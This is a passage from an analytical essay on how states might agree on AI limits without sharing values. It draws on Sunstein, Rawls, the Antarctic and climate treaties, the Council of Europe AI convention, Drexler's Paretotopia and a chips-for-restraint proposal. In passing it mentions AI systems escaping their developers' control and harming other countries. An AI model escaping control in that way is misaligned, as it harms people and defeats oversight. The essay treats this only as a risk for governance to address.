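The signatories reached what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized" agreement, in which the parties do not share a full chain of reasons from a general theory down to a concrete conclusion (*Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, 1994). Such agreements can form at different levels. People may accept a general principle but disagree about cases, as when everyone condemns murder but not everyone condemns abortion. They may accept a mid-level rule, such as a ban on racial discrimination, without sharing a theory of equality or a view on affirmative action. Or they may agree on who should win a particular case, and on a narrow rule that explains the result, without settling the underlying theory.

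Sunstein focuses mostly on agreement about particular results, because judges have to produce them every day. In his example, people without any theory of punishment can agree that a 60 mph speed limit makes sense and that a particular driver broke it. People can also agree to protect endangered species when some care about nature for its own sake, some about stable ecosystems and some about undiscovered medicines. This resembles the earlier case from Finke, in which several fears lead to the same limit on AI.

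His most detailed example is the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal courts. Some people urged its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the members ranked them differently. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but no data linked small differences in sentences to differences in crime. So the commission set both theories aside and based its guidelines mainly on the average of past sentences, which gave it a usable rule without a common ranking. Sunstein admits that such a rule may carry forward whatever ignorance or prejudice shaped the earlier sentences. A treaty that set its compute limit at the size of last year's largest training run would have the same weakness.

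The Universal Declaration is an agreement on general principles. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, observes that such agreements leave much of the key work to people who never agreed to the principles, often when they apply them. For instance, American legislators have created regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules must be "feasible" or leave "a margin of safety", and officials then had to work out what those terms meant. Sunstein nevertheless considers agreement on abstract formulations crucial to making constitutions, which might otherwise never get written.

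### Consensus and truce

Sunstein's idea concerns how far the parties' shared reasons go, not whether they will keep the agreement. The political philosopher John Rawls drew a different distinction that addresses the second question. In what he called an overlapping consensus, people with different religions or philosophies support the same political principles, each on their own moral grounds. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) presents this idea as related to Sunstein's but different. Sunstein says the two differ in the direction of agreement, since Rawls is more interested in people who disagree on particulars but can agree on abstractions.

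Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps because it would currently lose too much by breaking it. His standard example of a modus vivendi was a treaty between two states with opposed interests. Another was toleration between Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion, so where they tolerated each other, either side would have stopped once it was strong enough. An overlapping consensus should survive a shift in power, because each party accepts its principles for moral reasons, which do not disappear when the party becomes stronger.

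Suppose Norland accepts a compute cap because Sudria is ahead and the cap slows Sudria down. That reason disappears if Norland takes the lead. But if Norland accepts the cap because it believes that no government may risk the lives of other countries' citizens, its reason remains. Norland would sign the same text in either case, so Sudria could not learn Norland's reason by reading it. An incompletely theorized agreement is easier to sign because it leaves out the parties' reasons, but that omission also makes it harder to know whether the agreement is a truce or an overlapping consensus.

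The Declaration has survived a kind of shift in power. The UN had 58 members in 1948 and has 193 now, and most of the new ones are former colonies that had no part in the drafting. They could have outvoted the original members and discarded the text. Instead, 171 states reaffirmed it by consensus at a conference in Vienna in 1993. This is some evidence of an overlapping consensus, but it is weak because a government can easily praise the Declaration and go on jailing its critics.

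### From judges to AI researchers

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy, though to researchers rather than governments. They described two loose communities, one working on present harms of AI, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and the other on the possible dangers of much more advanced systems. Stix and Maas feared that politicians would treat a divided field as a set of interest groups and ignore it. As a warning, they cited nanotechnology, where a public quarrel in 2003 left a lasting caricature of the whole field. Their favourable example was the scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists largely agreed on concrete goals, maintained links with Soviet colleagues and helped prepare the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

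Stix and Maas recommend an incompletely theorized agreement when the underlying dispute looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is a norm of caution about publishing AI research that others could misuse. A researcher who worries about criminals and one who worries about future systems beyond human control could both support this norm. They also suggest joint work on military AI, disinformation, and technologies that let authorities shape what citizens see and believe.

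Stix and Maas acknowledge three drawbacks. Such an agreement may be brittle, because nobody has examined where it stops holding, and a new question about AI could break it without warning. It is also a stopgap, and adopting it too early may cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. Finally, the parties may settle on a phrase such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas call that the worst of both worlds, since it hides the disagreement and produces no policy. They advise staying close to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with specified safety tests.

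That advice applies to treaties better than the optimism does. Researchers who disagree over a joint policy paper can write separate ones, but if states disagree over a compute cap, one of them may start a training run that the others consider reckless, and the others may have to decide within weeks how to respond. Researchers also have no veto over each other's work and usually no military advantage to protect. Stix and Maas mention that others have proposed an overlapping consensus as a basis for cross-cultural cooperation on AI, but their own argument does not depend on it, and they give no evidence that it would work.

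### Antarctica: conduct without ownership

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and reserved the right to make their own. International law gave these countries a reason to compete, because a state can strengthen its title to territory by acting as its government. The claimants therefore opened post offices and appointed magistrates in places with almost no inhabitants. In 1952 Argentine forces fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay.

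Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington in December 1959. It reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste there, and guarantees freedom of scientific research. States with full voting rights may send observers to any station at any time. Most of these terms can be applied without agreeing which outcomes are good. For example, an inspector can check a research station for missiles without knowing which state owns the land.

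Article IV protects every party's position on ownership. Under its first paragraph, a party that signs the treaty does not give up a claim, weaken its basis for a possible future claim, or change its position on whether to recognise the claims of others. Under the second, nothing that happens while the treaty is in force can create, support or undermine a claim, and no party may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. A British weather station in the disputed sector therefore does not strengthen Britain's legal case, so Argentina has no legal need to respond with a station of its own.

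The claimants did not entirely trust this. Argentina flew one of its citizens, late in her pregnancy, to Esperanza base, where she gave birth in 1978, and Chile later arranged Antarctic births too. Under Article IV the births had no legal effect on the claims, but both governments evidently thought they might strengthen those claims if the treaty ever ended. Still, Britain and Argentina both stayed in the treaty when they fought a war in 1982 over the Falkland Islands, which lie north of the treaty's boundary at 60 degrees south.

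The parties interpret the treaty themselves, at regular meetings where they decide by consensus. A dispute can go to the International Court of Justice only if every party to the dispute agrees. They came closest to having to settle the question of ownership in the 1980s, when they negotiated rules for mining, because it is hard to license a mine without deciding who owns the ore and who collects the royalties. In 1988, after six years, they produced a convention that tried to balance claimants against non-claimants on the committees that would regulate mining. Australia and France then refused to ratify it, and it never entered into force. In 1991 the parties adopted a protocol that prohibits all mining except for scientific research, which let them avoid the question of ownership again.

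The mining ban has no expiry date and continues unless the parties agree to change it. From 2048, any party with full voting rights can ask for a conference to review it, but the conditions for lifting it are strict. One is that binding rules on mining must already be in force.

A disagreement about ends has reappeared elsewhere in the Antarctic system. A 1980 convention on marine life names conservation as its objective and defines conservation to include "rational use", which satisfied both the states that wanted to protect the Southern Ocean and the states that wanted to fish there. The members created a large protected area in the Ross Sea in 2016. But decisions on substance need consensus, and China and Russia have blocked further protected areas for years. The meaning of rational use is part of that argument.

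Norland and Sudria could borrow the technique by writing that nothing in their treaty counts as accepting the other's idea of a good society, and that nothing either does under it sets a precedent for how the world should use AI. This would help with the fear, described earlier, that a phrase in a preamble will one day decide a case. But a legal clause can keep Antarctic claims unchanged because they are legal claims. No clause could undo the three years of experience Sudria might gain in running hospitals, courts and an army with AI. Antarctica is also a somewhat easy case, because the parties disagreed mainly about who owned the ice and much less about what kind of world they wanted, and nobody had found minerals there worth extracting.

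### The climate convention: an undefined danger

The climate convention, opened for signature at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, is closer to the situation of AI. Almost every state joined. Article 2 sets the objective of stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, food production to remain secure and economic development to continue sustainably. The article specifies no temperature, concentration or date. It is close to the minimal text described earlier, since it names an outcome that every party rejects.

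Scientists could not supply the missing number by themselves. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, has acknowledged that research can inform the choice of a danger level but that the choice involves a value judgment. Two degrees of warming may be expensive for a rich country in a temperate zone, while it may leave a low-lying island state with no territory. Both governments could accept the same forecasts and still set different thresholds for danger, much as Norland and Sudria did with their 5% and 50%.

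The parties took eighteen years to agree on a numerical temperature goal. The European Union adopted a limit of two degrees above pre-industrial temperatures in 1996. The Copenhagen conference of 2009 produced a short political text that referred to two degrees, and the parties formally adopted that goal a year later in Cancún. They also promised to consider 1.5 degrees, because the small island states had insisted on it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 put both figures in one sentence, which sets the aim of holding warming "well below" two degrees and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5. This wording is constructively ambiguous, since a government could read either figure as the real goal.

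They had also disagreed about who should cut emissions, and by how much. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had set binding targets for rich countries only. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. In Paris the negotiators stopped trying to divide the burden. Each party must submit a national contribution of its own choosing every five years, and each new one should go further than the last, but the treaty does not oblige a party to achieve its target. A committee oversees compliance but cannot punish. In the terms used earlier, this is mostly procedural text, and its default is that each state does what it has chosen to do. Finke surveyed the Paris Agreement, the ozone treaties and several arms-control treaties, and found that none of them states criteria for ending the treaty entirely.

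States have been slow even to submit their contributions, which is the part that binds them. New ones, with targets for 2035, were due in February 2025, and only a small minority of the roughly 195 parties met the deadline. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* counted 60 parties that had submitted or announced one by the end of that September, accounting for 63% of global emissions. By the end of the climate conference in Belém in November, the number was around 120. The programme expected warming of 2.3 to 2.5 degrees over this century if every state carried out its pledges in full, and about 2.8 degrees under the policies already in place. The pledges would cut global emissions in 2035 to about 15% below their 2019 level. Limiting warming to two degrees would need a cut of about 35%, and limiting it to 1.5 degrees about 55%.

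These figures show a wide gap between the goal the parties accepted together and the efforts each chose separately. The agreement may still have helped, since the same programme's projections from before Paris were more than a degree higher. Cheaper solar panels and batteries account for part of the drop, but nobody can say exactly how much.

Judges have begun to settle what the diplomats left open, as Sunstein described. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave a non-binding advisory opinion on what states owe one another on climate. The Court treated 1.5 degrees as the parties' agreed primary goal, partly because of decisions they had taken at conferences after Paris. It also found that a state's freedom to choose its contribution has limits, and that each contribution must reflect the state's highest possible ambition. A government that signed in 2015 with two degrees in mind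 may feel that the Court has changed the bargain.

Shifts in power have also tested this agreement, and it has done worse than the Declaration. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. That same month, its president ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 convention too. Power had shifted within the United States, between parties with different views of what climate policy is for, and each change of government was enough to reverse the country's position. American support was closer to a domestic modus vivendi than to an overlapping consensus.

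### Whether silence only postpones the conflict

A critic could conclude that such agreements only postpone the argument. The parties sign because they have not discussed what divides them. Later a judge, a committee or a conference has to discuss it, perhaps in a crisis, and one side discovers that it never consented to what the treaty now requires. Delay may also favour whoever gains power in the meantime. On this view, Norland and Sudria should have their quarrel about citizens and the state before they sign, while each can still walk away.

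Sunstein grants that an incompletely theorized agreement can be unjust, and that people sometimes have to argue about fundamentals, but he sees advantages in postponing that argument. When judges decide a case on narrow grounds, the losers "lose a decision, but not the world", because nobody has ruled out their deeper convictions and they may win next time. Narrow agreements also leave room for views to change, whereas a complete theory of equality written into law a century ago would have frozen the prejudices of the day. And people with limited time may never finish arguing about fundamentals, so if they had to settle them first, they might never have any law.

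His reply depends on features of a legal system that treaties often lack. Judges hear a long series of cases, so the losing side can reasonably hope to win a later one. They work under a constitution that settles who makes the final decision, and the losers usually cannot leave. Sunstein makes his case mainly for courts, and accepts that elected politicians may and sometimes should argue from grand theories. Negotiators resemble the politicians more than the judges. If they defer the question of how society should use superintelligent AI, the first answer might be final, and the losers would then lose far more than one decision.

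The Antarctic Treaty supports Sunstein best. Its parties have put off the question of ownership for more than sixty years, through the Cold War and a war between two claimants, and in return they got demilitarisation, inspections and a great deal of science. The climate convention supports the critic. The question it left open came back as a dispute about the temperature goal, then about each state's share, and then before the Court. The Universal Declaration partly supports both, since its list of rights has lasted but the disagreement about which rights come first remains.

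The Antarctic and climate agreements differ largely in what happened while the question stayed open. Nobody was mining in Antarctica, and after 1991 mining was banned unless the parties agreed otherwise, so they could leave ownership undecided for another century and the minerals would still be in the ground. Greenhouse gases accumulated every year that governments debated the meaning of "dangerous", so delay favoured the states that wanted to keep emitting. A compute cap could put Norland and Sudria in either position. If it stopped AI capabilities from advancing, they could leave their dispute unresolved for a long time. But developers would keep improving their algorithms under the cap, and after ten years the two governments might find that the systems they had meant to argue about were already running.

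## A treaty that names its values: the Council of Europe convention on AI

The Council of Europe (2024), an organisation of 46 states best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, has tried the opposite approach by naming the values that AI must respect. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law aims to make everything people do with an AI system, from design to retirement, "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law" (Article 1).

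That article has the heading "Object and purpose", so an interpreter can find the purpose there instead of inferring it from a preamble and old drafts. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that human rights law is therefore integral to interpreting the whole treaty. For example, Article 8 requires "adequate transparency". A government that kept a scoring system secret would struggle to argue that its transparency was adequate merely because the system was efficient.

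Norland could cite Article 7 of the convention, which protects individual autonomy, and Sudria could cite Article 5, which covers democratic institutions, if its parliament had voted for the common plan. The preamble calls human rights, democracy and the rule of law "inherently interwoven", but that doesn't help when a majority votes to narrow individual choice.

### What the parties promise

Suppose a welfare office in Sudria uses an AI system to decide who receives housing benefit, and the system rejects a widow's application. If the convention bound Sudria, the government would have to keep records about the system, give her enough information to contest the decision, and give her a real chance to complain to a competent authority. Other articles require each party to assess risks throughout a system's life and to set up an independent body to oversee compliance.

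The convention creates no new human rights. Article 4 requires parties to keep AI consistent with their existing human rights obligations under international and domestic law, so it can require more of some parties than of others. The United States, which ratified only one of the two 1966 human rights covenants, would have fewer obligations under Article 4 than Norway, which ratified both.

The strength of the wording also varies from article to article:

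| Subject | What each party must do |
|---|---|
| Human rights (Article 4) | Take measures "to ensure" that AI activities are consistent with existing obligations |
| Democratic institutions (Article 5) | Take measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine them |
| Reliability (Article 12) | Take measures "as appropriate" to promote it |
| Supervised test environments (Article 13) | Nothing strictly; each party "is called upon" to enable them |
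| Bans (Article 16) | Assess the need for one where the party itself considers a use incompatible with the three values |

*The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*, a comment by the London barristers' chambers Doughty Street, describes the treaty's language as mostly encouragement and promotion. The Council of Europe had considered a more detailed treaty. Stoyanova traces the choice of a framework convention to a 2020 feasibility study, which gave three reasons for it: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to accept broad ones, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation.

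### Companies, security and research

A government that joins the convention cannot opt out of a value it dislikes, because Article 34 forbids all reservations except one for federal states. The articles themselves give governments flexibility instead.

Each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies that act for them. For all other companies, it can either apply the convention's principles and duties or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks those companies create. It must declare which it intends to do, and it may change the declaration at any time. The declarations in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, already differ. Norway will apply the principles to companies, and the European Union (EU) will do the same through its 2024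 AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures without naming any.

This choice settled one of the most contentious disputes in the negotiations. Drawing on interviews, Hoxtell (2025) reports in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that American officials could accept binding rules only for governments' use of AI, because Congress was still debating how to regulate companies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed them. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted the convention to cover companies unless a state asked for an exemption. The Americans largely won, although the Commission obtained the compulsory declaration. Hoxtell treats private companies as excluded, which is a little too strong, since every party must still address the risks that companies create.

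The exemption for national security is wider. No party has to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, "with the understanding" that these respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If a company trained a model that its own engineers could not control, the convention might therefore not apply until somebody tested or released it.

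### Who would interpret the values

Once the convention is in force, government representatives will meet as a Conference of the Parties. They can recommend how to interpret the text, discuss amendments and help to settle disputes. Each party must report to them within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The Conference cannot punish anyone, and parties that disagree about the meaning of an article must settle the dispute by negotiation or another peaceful method. An amendment takes effect only if every party accepts it. A party can leave with a little over three months' notice.

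The first few members must adopt the Conference's rules by consensus within a year, and Hoxtell expects them to set the precedent for how much governments disclose in their reports. Detailed reports would make the convention more effective but could discourage other states from joining.

In practice, national regulators and judges would mostly decide what "autonomy" or "adequate" means. Stoyanova and Hoxtell also think the convention could influence how the European Court of Human Rights interprets its own, older convention. The Court's rulings bind the 46 European states but not Canada or Japan, so the same phrase might come to mean different things in Norway and Japan.

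### Two years of signatures

The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. By October 2026, twenty states and the EU had signed it. Fifteen of the states belong to the Council of Europe, and the other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. But the Council of Europe's treaty page lists only one party, the EU. It ratified the convention in May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău, according to CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention*.

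The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three. None of its 27 countries has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Even if enough of them had ratified in October 2026, the convention could not have entered into force before February 2027.

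China, India and Russia did not take part in negotiating the convention and have not signed it. Hoxtell thinks the United States is highly unlikely to ratify it under the Trump administration. The convention therefore does not bind the United States or China, whose companies build the most capable models.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's explanation of the gap between signing and ratifying. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now it works mainly as a signal, and a government gains some reputation by signing without having to change its laws at once. A cautious government might prefer to wait before ratifying, because ratification takes parliamentary time and would bring closer the creation of the Conference of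 the Parties, which would have the power to build shared expectations about what the values require.

The delay is not yet unusual, however. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, which also needed five ratifications, took 31 months to enter into force. The AI convention had been open for signature for 25 months by October 2026.

### Whether the values kept states out

The absence of China, India and Russia from the AI convention is weak evidence that the words "human rights" and "democracy" kept them out, because the choice of forum had largely settled who would take part before anyone drafted Article 1. The Council of Europe exists to uphold those values, its members had already accepted them in the European Convention on Human Rights, and it expelled Russia in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. A state that did not help to write the AI convention cannot join it yet, even if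 it wants to, because ministers can invite such a state only after the convention enters into force, and only if every party agrees (Treaty Office of the Council of Europe, 2025).

The states that helped draft the treaty are a fairer test of its wording. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part, and five of them have signed. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not. It is unlikely that Australia or Costa Rica held back because it objects to democracy, and governments leave treaties unsigned for many more mundane reasons.

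In Hoxtell's account, governments bargained hard over how the treaty would treat companies and national security, and much less over whether AI should respect human rights. Many EU states, including Germany and France, preferred a text that many countries would join to a more demanding one, and could accept weaker terms because the AI Act would bind them anyway. Stoyanova, who reviewed the published drafts, confirms that the level of protection fell during the negotiations. The negotiators kept the named values in the text and secured American, British and Japanese signatures by making some of the duties optional.

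The Americans took the opposite side on national security and wanted the convention to cover it. The Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU member states had insisted on keeping security out of the AI Act. Hoxtell reports that the Americans took this position partly to keep out countries that disrespect human rights, such as China, which could then not become parties without accepting limits on their security services.

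So naming values can keep states out of a treaty, but that risk depends on the treaty's other terms. States that already share the values can sign easily, and may then fight over the duties. States that reject the values may tolerate them in a text that binds nobody, as most of the communist states did when they abstained on the Universal Declaration instead of voting against it. The risk should be highest when the text attaches a serious duty to a contested value and the treaty needs a state that contests that value. A treaty limiting compute would have this problem if its preamble committed the parties to democracy, since it would need China's chips to be under the same rules as everyone else's.

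Nobody has tested this directly by taking the same text to the United Nations and including China in the negotiations. *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, a commentary on the political science blog The Loop, doubts that negotiations there would produce a binding AI treaty at all. It compares the problem to that of the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Some authors would try to widen the membership by naming only negative human rights, which forbid governments from doing certain things to people.

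### Was it worth weakening the duties?

Civil society groups such as AlgorithmWatch and Access Now argued that most of the risks to human rights come from AI that private companies design and use, so a treaty that leaves companies to each government's discretion could be little more than symbolic. They also feared that governments would use the national security exemption to cover abuses, and they objected that governments had kept them out of the drafting group and made its papers confidential. They won some points, including the duty to assess AI's impact on rights and the condition that exempt security activities respect international law.

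Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiating committee, replied to this kind of criticism in an essay for Chatham House, a London think tank. He compares AI to the engine. Countries regulate engines through separate rules for vehicles, drivers and fuels rather than a single "engine law", and the rules differ between countries, though less for air traffic than for roads. He expects AI to need similarly varied rules under a few common principles. He also points out that Europe's system depends on a human rights court whose jurisdiction other countries have not accepted, so negotiators could not simply transfer it to a global treaty. A more flexible convention would allow more countries to join.

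The AI Act sorts systems into levels of risk, while the convention states its duties more abstractly. Stoyanova argues that this does not weaken the duties, because the convention requires consistency with human rights law. If she is right, a government could not excuse a harmful system merely by showing that it belongs to no listed category. The convention's effect would then depend largely on how willing judges are to enforce its general principles.

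Schneider's argument is harder to assess because the members he hoped for have not joined. The negotiators accepted weaker duties so that countries around the world would join, but two years later the only party is the EU, whose officials already knew that complying with the AI Act would satisfy the convention. Its ratification has probably changed little about how anyone builds AI. A stricter text might have done no better, since the United States would probably have refused to sign it. Ratifications by Japan and Canada would support Schneider's argument more than an American signature that may never lead to ratification.

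### Different rules for the same problems

Governments could also leave the values to each region and cooperate on problems. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a University of Cambridge study, finds this approach already in use outside Europe. The researchers collected 327 official documents on AI from 2015 to 2024: 72 from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), 85 from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20 group of large economies. They used a language model to help label the themes in each document. They then checked the quotations by hand, developed the themes themselves and mapped the connections between them.

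All four bodies gave priority to the same ten themes, including gender equality, education, work and climate policy, but differed in how they wanted to act on them. To reduce bias in algorithms, APEC favoured regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out systems under supervision, while ASEAN asked for fairness safeguards when companies deploy systems. The African Union wanted training data that reflect African cultural identity, and the G20 wanted data from many languages and cultures. Turobov and colleagues call this "functional equivalence", meaning that different institutions can reach similar outcomes with different tools. They conclude that countries can cooperate without identical laws and should start from shared problems instead of abstract principles.

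The documents support the claim about priorities better than the claim about outcomes. A communiqué can show that ministers promised to reduce bias, but someone would have to examine lending or hiring decisions to learn whether bias fell, and whether it fell as much under one approach as under another. Official documents also tend to leave out whatever the members could not agree on. The four bodies are not independent of one another either. Indonesia belongs to three of them, and the United States and China both belong to APEC and the G20, so some of the agreement may come from the same governments stating the same position more than once.

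The themes are also broad. "Digital economy" covers both the African Union's insistence on sovereignty over data and APEC's support for moving data freely across borders. Turobov and colleagues regard both policies as rational responses to different economic conditions, and that may be true. But the two bodies agree only that data policy matters, much as Norland and Sudria both care about safety but cannot agree whether to race or accept a cap.

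If Norland and Sudria adopted this approach, each would write its own AI rules and accept the other's as equivalent. They would need a standard for judging equivalence, and that standard could include the values they had left out. They might not need a strict standard for bias, because a country whose bias rules fail mostly harms its own borrowers and job applicants. But a country whose rules fail to keep an advanced AI system under control could harm everyone, so Norland would want to know exactly what Sudria's rules had to achieve before accepting them.

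## Proposals to name a good direction that many value systems can accept

A treaty could name a direction in which the parties want AI to take the world, instead of setting rules for how each country must govern AI. Three proposals describe directions broad enough that governments with opposed values might accept them. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, wants the parties to aim for growth that makes all of them far richer. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested making the world safe first and deciding what to do with it afterwards. MacAskill has since proposed a more general aim, "viatopia", a state of society from which people could still reach many good futures. None of these writers drafted a treaty, so the clauses quoted below are invented.

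### Gains large enough for everyone

Drexler calls a future "Paretotopian" if almost everyone would be better off in it and almost nobody worse off. The word comes from "Pareto improvement", economists' term for a change that benefits somebody and harms nobody. A treaty clause might read, "The Parties shall develop AI so that every Party gains substantially and none loses."

Drexler's 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* starts with two parties that divide a stock of resources. He returned to the argument in an August 2024 article of the same title in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. If the stock is fixed, whatever one party gains the other loses, but growth lets both gain. The table shows a party's later holdings as a multiple of what it has now, assuming that each party holds half the resources today.

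| Later share of the total | After 50% growth | After thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 0.3 times | 200 times |
| 50% | 1.5 times | 1,000 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 1,800 times |

If total resources grow by 50%, a party whose share falls from half to 10% loses 70% of its resources. If they grow a thousandfold, the same party ends up with 200 times what it started with, and even a 5% share would leave it with 100 times as much. If resources grow by a factor g, a party that starts with half ends up with more than it started with as long as its share stays above 1/(2g). That threshold is a third in the first case and 0.05% in the second.

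The stronger party could still nearly double its holdings by taking 90% of the total instead of half, but Drexler thinks this would tempt it less after enormous growth. He measures benefit by the logarithm of resources, so every doubling adds the same amount. On a base-10 scale, half of the total after thousandfold growth is worth 3 points more than a party's present holdings, and taking 90% would add only about 0.26 points to that gain.

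But on this scale the step from 50% to 90% is always worth 0.26, even if resources do not grow. Drexler discusses this difficulty in a footnote. His formula gives the same value to doubling an income of $100,000 as to doubling one of $100 million, although most people would care much more about the first. His argument therefore depends partly on the psychological claim that the second doubling seems unimportant to someone who hasn't yet had the first.

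It also depends on risk, and here the logarithms support his argument. Suppose that trying to take 90% may start a conflict that leaves the greedy party with a tenth of what it has today, a loss of 1 point. If resources are about to grow by 50%, the attempt is better for that party than an equal split as long as the chance of conflict is below 18%. If they are about to grow a thousandfold, the chance must be below 6%, because the party has much more to lose.

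All this assumes that governments foresee the whole expansion and decide all at once how to divide it. At 3.5% a year, which Drexler gives as the usual rate of world growth, a thousandfold increase would take about 200 years. If it came instead as seventeen rounds of 50% growth, and the parties bargained again in each one, they would face the stronger temptation seventeen times. Drexler therefore wants experts to draft agreements in advance through unofficial talks ("track two" diplomacy), so that governments have something to adopt when AI starts to transform their economies.

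### Parties that growth does not satisfy

Suppose Sudria's share falls from 50% to 5% while total resources grow a thousandfold. Sudria has 100 times as much as before, and Norland has 19 times as much as Sudria. If Sudria cares only about how it compares with Norland, no amount of growth will make up for this loss. If it cares about both its own resources and the ratio between the two countries, and counts each on the logarithmic scale, it gains 2 points for its resources and loses about 1.3 for the ratio. It would refuse the deal if it gave the ratio more than about 1.6 times as much weight as its own resources.

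A government can care about the ratio out of fear as well as envy, since a neighbour with 19 times the resources can buy 19 times as many weapons. Drexler replies that countries could build defences that don't threaten anyone, so unequal wealth need not make the poorer side unsafe. He says this needs further investigation, and he concedes that a desire for power over others remains a problem. That is a large concession for a treaty on superintelligence, because power over others is much of what Norland and Sudria fear.

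In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give reasons to doubt that the richer party would share its wealth out of generosity. They estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some desires also grow with wealth. A person could want a second galaxy as much as the first, or a larger art installation than a rival's.

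Growth fails in a different way when a party considers some outcome unacceptable no matter how many resources come with it. Suppose Norland holds that no state may watch all its citizens all the time. Making the surveillance state a hundred times richer would not remove that objection. To represent Norland's view, the model would have to give constant surveillance a score so low that no quantity of resources could offset it. With that score, Norland would reject any policy that raised the chance of such a state by one in a billion, whatever else the policy achieved. Few governments would go that far. A more realistic Norland would accept a small risk of constant surveillance but would not agree to it in exchange for any amount of resources.

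Drexler acknowledges that counting resources captures only one facet of a complex reality. The sample clause would make that facet decisive unless its drafters defined loss more fully. For example, an index of national wealth would show Sudria gaining even if its people had stopped governing themselves.

Abundance may even bring disputes about values into the open. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people with different ideas of a good life agree on health and wealth today because these are useful for almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who values pleasure may want a life of undifferentiated bliss, while someone who values satisfied preferences may see little point in it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that such groups could trade, with one shaping the Milky Way as it liked and the other taking the remaining accessible galaxies. Norland and Sudria could divide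 the future in the same way, but only if each could tolerate what the other did with its share.

### Paying for agreement with chips

Governments can also trade without naming a direction or saying which future they prefer. In a side payment, for example, one government gives another something valuable for accepting terms it would otherwise refuse.

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) proposed such a payment in September 2026, days after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most capable AI. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* responds to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wanted to keep advanced chips from China and make a deal with it. His deal would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to automate AI development.

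LawAI argues that these two aims conflict. China has fewer chips than the United States, so its best chance of catching up is to find better algorithms, and AI could help it find them. If China accepted limits on recursive self-improvement while the chip controls continued, it would give up that chance and remain behind. LawAI calls this strictly worse for China than no deal. It proposes that China agree to a ban on recursive self-improvement and that the United States in return give China equal access to the world's chips. The precedent is the arms treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted roughly equal numbers of weapons. Until there is a deal, LawAI would keep the controls, because lifting them is what the United States has to offer.

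Norland and Sudria could write: "While neither Party uses AI systems to automate AI research, Norland shall sell chips to Sudria on the terms it gives its own companies." This text doesn't say which outcomes are good, and officials could check the sales from invoices. The condition on AI research would be harder to check. A programmer who asks a model to fix a bug in its successor's training code is already using AI to develop AI, so someone would have to decide how much of this use to allow.

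The claim that a deal without chips would be strictly worse for China is too strong, because it counts only China's position relative to the United States. A mutual ban would also reduce the risk that an American system escapes control and does damage in China, and a Chinese government that feared this enough might accept the ban with the chip controls still in place. If China does care mainly about its relative position, LawAI's argument holds, but then the chips would worsen America's position by as much as they improved China's, and the United States would have to gain enough safety from the deal to make up for it. LawAI accepts that Chinese systems could catch up or even take the lead, and thinks a deal would probably require the United States to accept parity.

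Not everyone in Washington would accept parity with China in computing power. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* describes a policy that would tie the quality of exported chips to that of China's own, to keep a fixed American advantage. The United States would still sell chips, but it could not offer parity in exchange for anything.

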